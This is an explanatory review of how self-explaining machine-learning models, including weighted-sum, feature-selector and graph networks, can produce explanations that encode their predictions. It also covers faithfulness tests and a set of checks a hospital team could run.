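Suppose a model predicts whether patients will return to hospital. Feature x₁ is 1 for every patient, perhaps because it records that the patient was admitted and everyone in the data was. Feature x₂ is +1 for patients who live alone and −1 for everyone else. The score is

f = 2·sign(x₂)·x₁

where sign(x₂) is +1 for positive values and −1 for negative ones. The network outputs the coefficients (2·sign(x₂), 0):

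| | Contribution of x₁ | Contribution of x₂ | Score | Predicted risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lives alone | 2 × 1 = 2 | 0 × 1 = 0 | 2 | 88% |
| Lives with others | (−2) × 1 = −2 | 0 × (−1) = 0 | −2 | 12% |

The contributions add up exactly to the score, but they attribute all of it to x₁. Since x₁ is the same for both patients, only x₂ can explain why their risks differ. Another network could make the same predictions with the fixed coefficients (0, 2), which would correctly attribute the score to x₂.

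The gradient-matching penalty doesn't detect the problem. The slope of f with respect to x₁ is 2·sign(x₂), which equals the coefficient of x₁. The slope with respect to x₂ is zero at x₂ = +1 and x₂ = −1, because a small change in x₂ doesn't change its sign, and the coefficient of x₂ is also zero. The penalty is therefore zero at every patient's data point. Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola's stability condition also holds at these points, because the coefficients are constant in a neighbourhood of each one.

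The sign jumps at x₂ = 0, but no patient has that value. The example would also work without a jump. The first coefficient could rise smoothly from −2 to 2 as x₂ goes from −0.5 to 0.5, and stay flat outside that range. The penalty would then be nonzero only where there are no patients, and training computes it only at the data points.

Each coefficient is correct as a local slope. For a patient who lives alone, the score would be 2.2 if x₁ were 1.1, as its coefficient of 2 predicts, and changing x₂ from 1 to 1.1 would leave the score at 2, as its coefficient of 0 predicts. But neither change ever occurs. Patients do differ in whether they live alone, which changes the score by 4, and neither coefficient shows this.

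Richman and Wüthrich's derivative test would also miss the problem, because the derivatives of both coefficients are zero for every patient. Switching x₂ from 1 to −1 would reveal it, since the coefficient of x₁ would change from 2 to −2.

### How training can favour the wrong feature

So far, nothing favors the misleading coefficients over (0, 2), so a network might learn either. A penalty on coefficient size can favor the misleading ones. If x₁ is always 10 instead of 1, a coefficient of 0.2 or −0.2 produces the same scores, while x₂ still needs a coefficient of 2. A lasso-style penalty would then be ten times smaller for the misleading coefficients.

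Standardising the features rules out this case, because a constant feature becomes zero and contributes nothing. But a random feature can take its place. Let x₃ be +1 or −1 by coin flip, unrelated to the outcome, and let its coefficient be 2·sign(x₂)·sign(x₃). If x₂ is +1 and x₃ is −1, the coefficient is −2 and the contribution is (−2) × (−1) = 2. The contribution always equals 2·sign(x₂), and the gradient-matching penalty is again zero at every data point, yet the explanation attributes the entire prediction to x₃.

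### Feature selectors that encode their predictions

Much of the experimental evidence for label encoding comes from models that select features instead of weighting them. In these models, a selector network reads the whole input and chooses a few features. A predictor network then predicts from only those features, with the rest blanked out. The selected features serve as the explanation.

Jethani, Sudarshan and colleagues (2021) showed in *Have We Learned to Explain?* that training the two networks together can lead the selector to pass the answer to the predictor through its choice of inputs. They applied one such method, L2X, to handwritten digits and let it select a single pixel per image. One pixel is far too little to tell ten digits apart, but the predictor was right 96.0% of the time. The selector had identified the digit and encoded it in the pixel's position, and the predictor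 had learned which digit each position stood for.

To expose this code, Jethani and colleagues trained a separate network, EVAL-X, to classify digits from randomly chosen pixels. Since the choice was random, EVAL-X couldn't learn to associate the chosen positions with particular digits. Given the pixels that L2X had selected, it was right only 11.4% of the time, barely better than guessing.

They also prove that training rewards this behaviour. The best solution never selects more than one feature when the input fully determines the class, there are at least as many features as classes, and the loss penalises the number of selected features.

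Chest X-rays gave a similar result. The task was to recognise an enlarged heart, which about half of the patients had. L2X was 75.0% accurate, but EVAL-X reached only 54.0% with the parts of the image that L2X had selected. Two radiologists ranked the explanations from four methods for 50 X-rays. REAL-X, the remedy that Jethani and colleagues propose, came first with an average rank of 1.08, and L2X came last with 3.57.

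Puli, Nguyen and Ranganath (2024), in *Explanations that reveal all through the definition of encoding*, prove that EVAL-X and two other scores can rank explanations with encoding at least as high as those without it. They develop a score that ranks them correctly and use it to find encoding in explanations that large language models wrote for the sentiment of film reviews.

### Features that decide which rule applies

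In the two-feature example, x₂ determines how x₁ affects the prediction. Selectors tend to leave out features like x₂. Jethani and colleagues illustrate this with predicting deaths among patients with chest pain. If a patient's level of troponin, a blood marker of heart injury, is abnormal, doctors should look at images of the heart. If it is normal, a chest X-ray might be more informative. A selector can choose the heart images for the first group and the X-ray for the second. The predictor can then tell which rule to apply from the input it receives, so troponin influences every prediction without appearing in any explanation.

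In theory, the best solution under the training objective always omits the feature that decides which rule applies if each rule uses a different set of other features. In three artificial tasks, L2X and a similar method called INVASE selected the deciding feature in 24% to 62% of cases, although it mattered in all of them.

Ellinson, Afshar and Cripps (2026), in *Hide&Seek*, found much the same in repeated runs, where INVASE identified the deciding feature about 51% of the time and L2X about 58%. They explain that the figure can be close to half because these methods replace unselected features with zero, and the zero can itself carry information. Suppose temperature determines which drinks affect a café's profit. The selector can replace the temperature with zero on every warm day, and the predictor learns that a zero means warm. Temperature then appears in the explanation only on cold days.

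INVASE found nearly every relevant feature except the one that decided which rule applied. When Ellinson and colleagues corrected only that omission, the share of relevant features found rose from 83–90% to at least 99.8%.

### Meaningless explanations that achieve the best possible loss

*GNN Explanations that do not Explain and How to Find Them* (Azzolin, Teso and colleagues, 2026) studies the problem in neural networks for graphs. A graph is a set of nodes connected by edges, such as the atoms and bonds of a molecule. In a self-explaining graph network, an extractor picks out part of the graph as the explanation, and a classifier makes the prediction from that part.

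In the main example, each graph has red and blue nodes, plus one isolated green node and one isolated violet node. The task is to decide whether blue nodes outnumber red ones. The extractor can count the nodes itself, then pass the classifier the violet node if blue is in the majority and the green node otherwise. The classifier only has to learn that violet means yes and green means no. The predictions are perfect, but each explanation contains only a node that appears in every graph and does not affect the correct answer.

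Azzolin and colleagues prove that explanations like these can achieve the lowest possible expected loss in five published designs. The theorem assumes that the graph fully determines the answer, that the extractor marks every node as either clearly relevant or clearly irrelevant, and that each class has its own node that appears in every graph. Most of these designs penalise larger explanations as well as prediction errors. A single green or violet node allows a perfect prediction and is also the smallest possible explanation, so no other explanation can achieve a lower loss. A second theorem covers larger parts of the graph, which don't have to appear in every graph. A meaningless part can do at least as well as the true explanation if it is no larger.

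The choice of colours is arbitrary too. Another network could make identical predictions but show a green node when blue is the majority and a violet node otherwise, so the same node would serve as the explanation for opposite answers in the two networks.

### A test for sufficient explanations

Azzolin and colleagues propose the Extension Sufficiency Test to detect such explanations. It keeps the explanation in place, deletes other parts of the graph and checks whether the prediction changes:

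EST(R, G) = max d(f(G), f(G′)), over all G′ that contain R and are part of G

Here G is the full graph, R is the explanation, f is the whole network, and d measures the difference between two predictions. If the explanation were sufficient, deleting anything outside R would not change the prediction.

Suppose the explanation for a graph with three red nodes and five blue ones is the violet node. Deleting three blue nodes leaves the violet node in place, but red nodes now outnumber blue ones three to two. The extractor switches to the green node and the prediction changes, so the explanation fails the test. Trying every deletion would take too long, so Azzolin and colleagues tried up to 50 per graph and counted the explanation as failing if any deletion changed the predicted class.

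Older measures can miss the problem because they allow only certain changes. Some delete only edges, which doesn't change the number of red and blue nodes. Others delete everything outside the explanation at once. If the explanation is the green node, this leaves no red or blue nodes. The extractor treats this tie like a red majority, so it still shows the green node and the prediction stays the same.

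Azzolin and colleagues also showed that someone who controls the training can plant meaningless explanations deliberately, for example to hide the use of a protected attribute. This gave them explanations that they knew to be bad, on which they could compare the measures. The table shows the percentage that each measure rejected, as a range across three designs:

| What the measure changes | Red and blue nodes | Digits | Molecules | Sentences |
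|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deletes everything outside the explanation | 12–32% | 65–93% | 21–70% | 8–51% |
| Deletes random edges | 0–11% | 99% | 70–75% | 4–14% |
| Swaps in the rest of another graph | 0–3% | 99% | 99% | 7–14% |
| Extension Sufficiency Test | 48–49% | 100% | 94–97% | 49–62% |

The older measures worked well on the digits but rejected almost none of the bad explanations in some other cases. The new test was much more consistent, though it still missed about half of the bad explanations on two datasets. Allowing more deletions per graph raised its rejection rate to about 65%. The test can also reject good explanations, because deleting many parts of a graph may make it unlike anything in the training data, and that alone may change the prediction. Azzolin and colleagues accept these false alarms in order to miss fewer bad explanations.

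### Bad explanations after ordinary training

They then trained the same three designs in the ordinary way, with settings that encouraged small explanations. Some of the results were:

| Data | Design | Accuracy | Explanations that failed the test | What the explanations showed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Digits | SMGNN | 86.8% | 99.5% | Background |
| Digits | GSAT | 94.7% | 2.4% | The digit |
| Red and blue nodes | SMGNN | 98.9% | 86.8% | Green and violet nodes |
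| Sentences | SMGNN | 83.0% | 4.3% | Emotional words |
| Sentences | DIR | 82.5% | 49.5% | Punctuation and common words |
| Sentences | GSAT | 84.0% | 0.0% | The whole sentence |

Meaningless explanations can therefore arise unintentionally, even when a model is highly accurate. SMGNN was almost perfectly accurate on the red and blue nodes, yet most of its explanations failed. Whether explanations are meaningful also depends on more than the model's design, since SMGNN mostly highlighted the background of the digits, but in sentences it picked out words that express emotion.

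GSAT's perfect result on the sentences is less impressive than it looks, because the test detects explanations that leave out something important but not those that include a lot of irrelevant material. For example, an explanation consisting of the whole sentence can't fail, because there is nothing left to delete.

### From selected parts to weighted sums

Like L2X, these graph networks select parts of the input, and most of them don't compute a weighted sum. The experiments therefore don't show directly that a network with input-dependent coefficients will encode its answers. We have to infer that from what the two kinds of model share. In both, one network reads the whole input and controls the final step, and the explanation shows only that step. The two-feature example shows that adding up visible terms doesn't prevent encoding.

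In one respect, encoding the answer is easier with a weighted sum than in L2X, where the predictor has to learn what each pixel position stands for. In a weighted sum, any nonzero feature gives the right score if its coefficient has the right size and sign. The coefficient can also encode a degree of confidence. With x₁ = 1, a coefficient of 2 gives a probability of 88%, and a coefficient of 0.5 gives 62%.

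On the other hand, a weighted sum usually lists all the features, including those with a coefficient of zero. Someone who compared the tables for many patients would notice that x₁ never changes and so can't account for the differences between them. A doctor who sees only one patient's table can't tell that x₁ is constant.

Jethani and colleagues also warn in their discussion that a network that outputs the parameters of a linear model for each case can encode the answer in those parameters, though they don't test this. Two findings about weighted sums support this warning. Lobet and Chiaromonte's networks could classify images accurately with random-looking maps, and without a safeguard, the contextual network of Al-Shedivat and colleagues used each of its two linear models for only one class.

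### Possible but not inevitable

These results may show only that such failures are possible. Azzolin and colleagues say their theorem shows that a meaningless solution exists, not that training will find it, and some of their networks produced good explanations. To fail in the two-feature example, the network has to learn a coefficient that changes with x₂, when a fixed coefficient on x₂ would be enough. Training may well find the simpler solution first.

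The reply is correct, but it doesn't help much with a particular model. In the ten cases where the graph networks were accurate enough to analyse, the average failure rate ranged from 0% to 99.5%, and Azzolin and colleagues point out that practitioners can't control which kind of solution training finds. INVASE does occasionally select the deciding feature, but Jethani and colleagues attribute this to incomplete optimisation, so training it better could make its explanations worse.

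The risk probably also depends on how predictive the weighted features are. If they predict the outcome well with fixed coefficients, the network gains little accuracy by encoding the answer in the coefficients. If they predict it weakly by themselves, as single pixels do, most of the accuracy has to come from the choice of coefficients.

### Restricting what the coefficient network reads

Suppose the coefficient network in the two-feature example could read only x₁. Since x₁ never changes, the coefficients would be the same for every patient, and only (0, 2) would give the right scores. The explanation would then attribute the scores to x₂, the feature that matters.

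Contextual networks can apply a similar restriction by computing the coefficients from separate context data, as in the Uganda study, but that data can still contain enough information to predict the answer. Similarly, some concept models have a side-channel, which gives the predictor information that the concepts leave out. *Quantifying the Accuracy-Interpretability Trade-Off in Concept-Based Sidechannel Models* (2025) proposes measuring how often the prediction stays the same when the side-channel is removed.

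*Local Feature Selection without Label or Feature Leakage* (Oosterhuis, Lyu and Anand, 2024) proves that a feature selection leaks no information if and only if its probability depends only on the values of the selected features. Suppose two independent features are each 0 or 1, and the answer is their sum. A selector that breaks this rule can show only the first feature if both are 1, only the second if exactly one is 1, and nothing if both are 0. The predictor then always knows the answer without ever seeing both features. Under the rule, perfect predictions would require showing both features every time.

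Their method follows the rule by choosing features in rounds. Each choice can depend only on the features already selected, and the method can't remove a feature later. For chest pain, it could select troponin for every patient and then choose the heart images or the X-ray depending on the result. Troponin would then appear in every explanation. Puli and colleagues similarly describe explanations without encoding as "what you see is what you get", because they contain all the informative inputs used to produce them.

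A weighted sum could follow the same principle if each coefficient were listed with the inputs that the coefficient network used to compute it. A table might show, for example, that a walking coefficient of −0.6 depends on the patient's age and hospital ward. This would be useful only if each coefficient depended on a few inputs, so the designer would have to give up many possible interactions.

### Changing the training or limiting capacity

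Other remedies let the selector use the whole input but keep the predictor from learning a code. REAL-X trains the predictor on random selections, as EVAL-X does. Hide&Seek, by Ellinson and colleagues, mixes each feature with a value drawn at random from the data, so a zero can't act as a signal. In their tests, both methods identified the deciding feature about 100% of the time. These remedies don't apply directly to a weighted sum, because its final step is plain addition, which has no code to learn.

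Al-Shedivat and colleagues' safeguard is better suited to a weighted sum. It discourages coefficients that still give a confident average prediction when applied to other cases. This works for the two-feature example, where the coefficients (2, 0) give every patient a risk of 88%. But it fails if the network uses a coin flip, x₃, to convey its answer. A coefficient of 2 on x₃ gives half of the patients a score of 2 and the other half a score of −2, so the average prediction is 50% and the safeguard doesn't discourage the coefficient.

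Designers can also limit the coefficient network's capacity, as Al-Shedivat and colleagues do with a dictionary of linear models. But two models, with coefficients (2, 0) and (−2, 0), are enough to encode a yes-or-no answer. A small dictionary therefore doesn't prevent this kind of encoding, but it makes it easier to spot, because someone who inspected the models would notice that each gives every patient the same prediction.

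A small coefficient network, such as DeepCoDA's with 16 hidden units, could not easily recognise an object in a photograph and encode it in the coefficients. But a single unit can encode whether x₂ is positive or negative. Limiting capacity therefore helps most when the answer is hard to compute from the inputs, and does little when one recorded feature, such as a defendant's race, is enough to shift the prediction.

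## Testing whether the coefficients report what the model uses

A misleading table of contributions looks just like an accurate one, so developers have to test the model behind it. Most tests change something, run the model again and compare the new output with what the explanation implied. The results depend heavily on what the test changes.

### The 2018 faithfulness experiment

Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola tested the coefficients by removing features one at a time. If the coefficients are faithful, removing a feature with a high coefficient should sharply lower the probability of the predicted class, so they measured how strongly the coefficients correlated with these drops. They removed a feature by setting its coefficient to zero, which they considered more reliable than painting a pixel black or giving it an average value, as is done with ordinary image classifiers.

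The test covered handwritten digits, using learned concepts, and several standard tabular datasets, where the network was compared with LIME and SHAP. The correlations appear only in charts, and the text doesn't give their values.

The test is nearly circular. Patient A, in the earlier example with varying coefficients, had a score of −2.2 and a risk of 10%. Setting each coefficient to zero in turn gives:

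| | Coefficient | Contribution | Score without it | Risk without it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Age | 0.2 | 1.6 | −3.8 | 2% |
| Admissions | 0.5 | 0 | −2.2 | 10% |
| Walking distance | −0.6 | −1.8 | −0.4 | 40% |

The test deletes a feature's term from the sum, so the score always changes by exactly that feature's contribution, however the network computed its coefficients. For patient A, the drops in risk correlate at 0.96 with the contributions and 0.90 with the coefficients. These correlations are below 1 only because the logistic function converts scores to risks nonlinearly and because a coefficient leaves out the feature's value, neither of which is related to faithfulness.

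A's walking distance is still in the coefficient network's input, so the other coefficients stay the same. With learned concepts, the coefficient network also still receives every pixel. Passing the test therefore confirms that the software displays the numbers it adds up, but it can't show where those numbers came from.

### Three tests of one misleading model

The two-feature example, f = 2·sign(x₂)·x₁, shows how much the type of removal matters. Feature x₁ is 1 for every patient, and x₂ is +1 for patients who live alone and −1 for the rest. The explanation credits x₁ with the whole score, although only x₂ differs between patients. Suppose half of the patients live alone. For one of them, whose score is 2, three tests give these changes in the score:

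| Test | Applied to x₁ | Applied to x₂ |
|---|---|---|
| Set the coefficient to 0 | 2 | 0 |
| Set the feature's value to 0 | 2 | Depends on the network |
| Use the value from a random patient | 0 | 4 half of the time, otherwise 0 |

Setting either the coefficient or x₁ to 0 supports the misleading explanation, but no patient has an x₁ of 0. Setting x₂ to 0 represents a patient halfway between living alone and living with others. If the first coefficient rises smoothly from −2 to 2 between those two cases, the score at x₂ = 0 is 0, and the two features appear equally important in the test.

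Only the replacement test gives the right answer. It replaces a feature's value with one from another patient and reruns the whole model, including the coefficient network. Every other patient also has x₁ = 1, so replacing x₁ changes nothing, while replacing x₂ can turn a score of 2 into −2. The test also works when a network produces its score through the term for a coin flip, x₃. The coefficient of x₃ changes sign whenever x₃ does, so replacing x₃ leaves the score unchanged even though x₃ has a large contribution.

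Developers can learn how much each part of the model contributes to a change in the score by giving the new value to only one part. For example, if patient A walked another 100 metres, the score would fall by 1.0, with 0.6 coming from the final sum and 0.4 from the coefficient network.

The size of the change need not match the contribution, because random replacements, like SHAP, compare a patient with other patients instead of with zero. Replacing one feature at a time can also miss features the model uses when either one alone is enough to produce the prediction. If a model predicts high risk for anyone who lives alone or has no carer, replacing just one of these entries changes nothing for a patient with both, so developers also need to replace related features together.

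### Measures that disagree

Researchers have turned removal into several numerical measures. Shanklin, Němeček and Biega (2026), in *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness*, compare three of them:

- **Comprehensiveness** removes the features that the explanation selects and measures how far the predicted probability falls. A large fall is good.
- **Sufficiency** keeps only those features and measures the same fall. A small fall is good.
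- **Infidelity** changes the input by a random amount I and checks whether the explanation's weights φ predict the change in the score s. It is the average of (φ·I − [s(x) − s(x − I)])², and zero is perfect.

Shanklin and colleagues show that any two of these measures can rank the same two explanations in opposite orders. Suppose a model gives a patient a 90% risk, and one explanation selects admissions while another selects poor walking:

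| Explanation | Risk without that feature | Risk with only that feature |
|---|---|---|
| Admissions | 80% | 50% |
| Poor walking | 60% | 10% |

Poor walking scores better on comprehensiveness, because removing it lowers the predicted risk by 30 points, while removing admissions lowers it by only 10. Admissions score better on sufficiency, because the predicted risk falls by 40 points when only admissions are kept and by 80 when only poor walking is kept. This could happen if poor walking matters mainly for people who live alone, while admissions raise the risk by themselves.

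The same coefficients can have different infidelity depending on how large a change is tested. In the two-feature example, the coefficients perfectly predict the effect of tiny changes, so the infidelity is zero. If the test instead changes x₂ from 1 to −1, the coefficients predict no change in the score, but it falls by 4, so the squared error is 16.

Shanklin and colleagues conclude that the general idea of faithfulness does not settle such choices, and that people have to justify them by the purpose of the explanation. They apply this to the notices in which US lenders must state their principal reasons for refusing credit. A doctor who asks why two patients have different risks needs a test that uses differences between real patients.

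Azzolin, Longa and colleagues (2025), in *Reconsidering Faithfulness in Regular, Self-Explainable, and Domain Invariant GNNs*, found the same problem in graph networks. When the sufficiency test could both delete edges and swap in parts of other graphs, one design scored 81 and another 78. When it could only delete edges, the order reversed, with the first design scoring 82 and the second 84. They also show that common measures of necessity don't account for irrelevant material in an explanation. When they enlarged the explanations from 30% to 90% of the graph, one such measure rose from 18 to 21, while their own measure, which deletes a fixed number of edges, fell from 54 to 34.

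### Patients who could not exist

Setting patient A's age to zero produces an unrealistic input, a newborn who can walk 300 metres. A network trained on adults might output anything for this input, so the result may reveal little about how the network behaves on real patients. Subhash and colleagues stress that the choice of replacement value strongly affects these measures. *On the Limits of Sufficient Explanations* (Weinbauer, Stadler and colleagues, 2026) lists several remedies, such as averaging over plausible replacements, training the model on incomplete inputs, or training a separate network for the evaluation, as Jethani and colleagues did with EVAL-X.

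A hospital could also draw each replacement from patients who are similar in other respects. This avoids creating impossible patients but can hide what the model uses. Suppose the records list weight in both kilograms and pounds. Patients with the same weight in pounds also have the same weight in kilograms, so replacing the kilogram value never changes it. The model would appear to ignore kilograms even if it used no other input. Random replacements would reveal the dependence, but they would also create patients whose two weights contradict each other. Both versions are therefore worth running.

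Some failures come from the task. Weinbauer and colleagues point out that "great" can't be a sufficient explanation for a positive review if "not great" makes a review negative. In nine of the ten text, protein and molecule datasets they examined, at least one whole example was contained in another with a different label. No explanation made from parts of the input can be fully sufficient for the contained example.

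In a table with fixed columns, no complete record is part of another, so the full record is always a sufficient explanation, though not a helpful one. If a short explanation of a patient's risk fails, the cause must therefore be something other than one record being part of another.

### Retraining without a feature

Another way to avoid unrealistic inputs is to delete a feature from all the data and train a new model, a method called ROAR ("remove and retrain"). In the two-feature example, a model trained without x₁ could still predict perfectly, while one trained without x₂ would have to guess, so retraining also identifies x₂ as the feature that matters.

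But the hospital wants to check the original model's explanation, and retraining produces a different model. If the records also show whether a patient has help at home, the new model could use that entry in place of x₂, even if the original relied entirely on x₂. Retraining shows whether the rest of the data can replace a feature, which is useful when deciding what to collect. Shanklin and colleagues' framework covers only tests of a fixed model, so it leaves out ROAR.

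### Comparing explanations with random ones

In *How Faithful are Self-Explainable GNNs?*, Christiansen, Villadsen and colleagues (2023) tested four self-explaining graph networks on four datasets, two of molecules and two of artificial graphs in which small shapes determine the answer. A faithfulness score means little without a comparison, so for every explanation they also scored a randomly chosen part of the graph the same size as the explanation.

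One of their measures, unfaithfulness, compares the predicted probabilities for the whole graph with those for the explanation alone. It is 0 if they are identical and approaches 1 as they diverge. Another removes the explanation and counts how often a prediction changes from right to wrong or the reverse, so a high value is good. Some of the results, averaged over five training runs, were:

| Data | Design | Accuracy | Unfaithfulness | Unfaithfulness, random part | Changed by removal | Changed by removal, random part |
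|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blood-brain barrier | PIGNN+P | 86% | 0.07 | 0.16 | 33% | 22% |
| Blood-brain barrier | GISST | 87% | 0.22 | 0.15 | 16% | 20% |
| Mutagenic molecules | ProtGNN | 82% | 0.00 | 0.00 | 34% | 20% |
| House or ring | PIGNN+P | 100% | 0.50 | 0.42 | 1% | 50% |
| House or ring | PIGNN+T | 98% | 0.03 | 0.08 | 58% | 56% |

For mutagenic molecules, the explanations and random parts both got a perfect score of 0.00. The worst result is in the fourth row, where the network identified every shape correctly, but removing its explanation almost never affected its predictions, while removing a random part affected half of them.

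Christiansen and colleagues left out two combinations in which the network predicted poorly. Random parts scored at least as well as the explanations in five of the other 14 on unfaithfulness and in seven on removal. No design was consistently faithful across datasets. They conclude that common measures lack a natural reference value and can mislead when reported alone. *Beyond Topological Self-Explainable GNNs* (2025) follows them in reporting a ratio.

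They call their results preliminary, and the mutagenic dataset has only 188 molecules, which leaves about 19 for each test. They suggest that the failures may arise because three of the four designs compare a graph with learned prototypes. The explanation may be faithful to the prototypes but lose accuracy when the network translates it into nodes and edges. A weighted sum of learned concepts carries a similar risk, because the names people give the concepts may not accurately describe them, even though the contributions are exact for the concept values.

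Most of these networks select parts instead of weighting them. *Interpretable Hypergraph Learning via Neural Additive Models* (2026) uses metabolic reaction data to test a model that adds up visible terms. The model's own terms and gradient times input, a post-hoc method, both beat random scores by a wide margin. On comprehensiveness, the model's terms scored higher on two reaction networks and gradient times input scored higher on the other two, so exact addition didn't guarantee a better score than a post-hoc method.

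A measure that doesn't account for the relevant changes is unreliable, even with a comparison to random explanations. When Azzolin and colleagues planted explanations they knew to be bad, several common measures failed to detect most of them.

### Synthetic data with known answers

Developers can also create data for which they know the right explanation. The newest results for networks that output a linear model for each case come from Hammer and colleagues, who used XAI-Bench, a collection of artificial datasets. They compared the original design with their own version, which penalises coefficients that predict nearby outputs badly. They also compared both with random scores and with LIME and SHAP applied to an ordinary neural network.

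Their main measure is infidelity divided by the variance of the changes to the input, which makes it roughly the squared error of the coefficients as local slopes. They also calculated the correlation with Shapley values:

| Data | Measure | Random | LIME | SHAP | Original design | With penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | Infidelity (lower is better) | 5.98 | 0.00 | 0.09 | 0.02 | 0.00 |
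| Linear | Shapley correlation | 0.07 | 0.89 | 0.88 | 0.88 | 0.89 |
| Curved | Infidelity | 6.00 | 0.43 | 1.61 | 0.30 | 0.09 |
| Curved | Shapley correlation | 0.07 | 0.13 | 0.09 | −0.03 | −0.04 |
| With jumps | Infidelity | 8.81 | 3.20 | 4.38 | 3.95 | 0.13 |
| With jumps | Shapley correlation | 0.06 | 0.82 | 0.67 | 0.34 | 0.81 |

The original design did well on the linear data but poorly on the data with jumps, where its coefficients approximated slopes no better than LIME's did. Adding the penalty fixed most of this problem. The penalized network's low infidelity is partly expected, because the penalty trains it on almost the same quantity that infidelity measures. Its better correlation with Shapley values on the data with jumps is more independent evidence of improvement. On the curved data, the penalty greatly improved the slopes but not the correlation, so good slopes don't guarantee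 good attributions.

Some of the other measures barely separated real explanations from random ones, which the networks' scores alone would not have shown. On the curved data, random numbers scored 0.56 on a general faithfulness measure, while both versions of the network scored 0.61. A measure of monotonicity, based on retraining, ranked random numbers first on two of the three datasets.

Hammer and colleagues then tested the penalty on seven real datasets, chosen because standard methods do relatively badly on them. The penalty reduced infidelity to nearly zero and raised the average AUC from 0.808 to 0.818. But logistic regression, which uses the same coefficients for every case, averaged 0.820. On these datasets, varying the coefficients made the explanations harder to understand without improving the average AUC.

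If the coefficients in a synthetic test don't match the formula used to generate the data, the explanation may be unfaithful, or the coefficients may accurately describe a model that learned the wrong formula. Developers should first check that the predictions are about as accurate as the noise allows. Passing the test is also evidence only for data of similar difficulty. Synthetic features are often independent, whereas hospital records contain many overlapping entries.

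### What agreement with post-hoc methods shows

Developers often compare the contributions with post-hoc attributions and take agreement as reassurance. How reassuring it is depends on the method. For a patient who lives alone in the two-feature example:

| Method | x₁ | x₂ |
|---|---|---|
| The model's contributions | 2 | 0 |
| Gradient times input | 2 | 0 |
| SHAP, relative to all patients | 0 | 2 |

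Gradient times input agrees perfectly with the coefficients because both reflect only tiny changes in the features, so both miss the effects of larger changes. SHAP replaces features with values from other patients and assigns importance only to x₂. Agreement is therefore better evidence when the post-hoc method uses values from real patients.

The contributions may be right even when they disagree with SHAP, since the two methods may use different baselines or divide an interaction differently. But if a feature has a large contribution and its SHAP value is zero for every patient, or the reverse, the developers should run the replacement test.

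Agreement with a model also does not show whether the model is right. In *Faithful to What?*, Eshbaugh (2025) trained a neural network to predict medical insurance costs and then fitted a linear model to the network's predictions. The linear model reproduced 92% of the variation in those predictions but missed what made the network accurate. It explained only 67% of the variation in actual costs, compared with 87% for the network and 78% for a linear model trained directly on the costs.

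### Whether clinicians decide better

No published study appears to have tested whether clinicians make better decisions when they see input-dependent coefficients. The closest evidence, from other kinds of explanation, is discouraging. *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?*, a review, describes a study of 35 neurosurgeons who were right 82.5% of the time on their own, 87.7% with an AI prediction, and 88.5% with a prediction and a heat map explaining it. Almost all of the improvement came from the prediction, and 31% of the changes surgeons made because of the explanation were wrong.

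*Explainable deep learning framework incorporating medical knowledge for insulin titration in diabetes* reports a smaller study with eight clinicians and 40 patient records. The clinicians chose insulin doses without AI, with an AI-recommended dose, and with both a recommended dose and an explanation. Accuracy was slightly higher with explanations, but the difference was not statistically significant. With only eight clinicians, the study could easily have missed a moderate benefit.

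Other research, such as *How Best to Explain Machine Learning Models to Clinicians*, examines which explanations clinicians value, but people can value an explanation that doesn't help them. *From explainability to clinical actionability* similarly argues that feature attributions can reveal implausible behaviour in a model but don't establish that the model improves decisions.

A simpler user test is to ask people to predict what the model will do. According to *Explain Yourself, Briefly! Self-Explaining Neural Networks with Concise Sufficient Reasons* (2025), earlier research found that people predicted better after seeing several sets of sufficient features than after seeing additive attributions. Input-dependent coefficients could make prediction even harder, because one patient's table doesn't show how the coefficients would change.

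### Checks a hospital team could run

The team should begin with the cheapest checks, because a failure may make the later ones unnecessary.

1. **List what the coefficient network reads and whether the intercept varies.** If the network reads only separate context data, no weighted feature can influence the coefficients directly. A fixed intercept can't carry the answer for a particular patient.
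2. **Train a model with fixed coefficients on the same features.** If it is clearly less accurate, the team can rule out that a simpler model would have done. If it is about as accurate, the team should probably use it.
3. **Set every feature to its average in the final sum, but leave the coefficients and intercept as they were.** A large fall in accuracy rules out that the coefficients and intercept give the answer without the displayed values. This check catches the two-feature example, where x₁ already equals its average and accuracy doesn't fall at all. It misses an answer conveyed through a coin flip.
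4. **Replace each feature with other patients' values and rerun the whole model.** The team should include entries that the coefficient network reads but the table omits. A pass rules out large contributions from features that have no influence, including the coin flip, and strong influence from features with no visible contribution.
5. **Repeat the replacements with similar patients and with groups of related features.** Consistent results make it unlikely that the earlier ones came from impossible patients or from features that back each other up.
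6. **Score random explanations with the same measures.** If the real explanations do clearly better, the team can rule out that any list of features would have passed.
7. **Keep the hospital's real records but invent outcomes from a known formula, then train the same design on them.** The formula should include a feature that only decides how another one counts. A pass rules out that the design fails even when the right answer is known and the records are as tangled as the hospital's own.
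8. **Train the model several times and compare the coefficients for the same patients.** Similar coefficients rule out that a patient's main risk factor depends on the random starting weights.
9. **Run a trial in which clinicians see either the prediction alone or the prediction with its contributions.** Some of the predictions should be wrong. If the clinicians who see contributions make better decisions, the team can rule out that the prediction alone accounts for the benefit.
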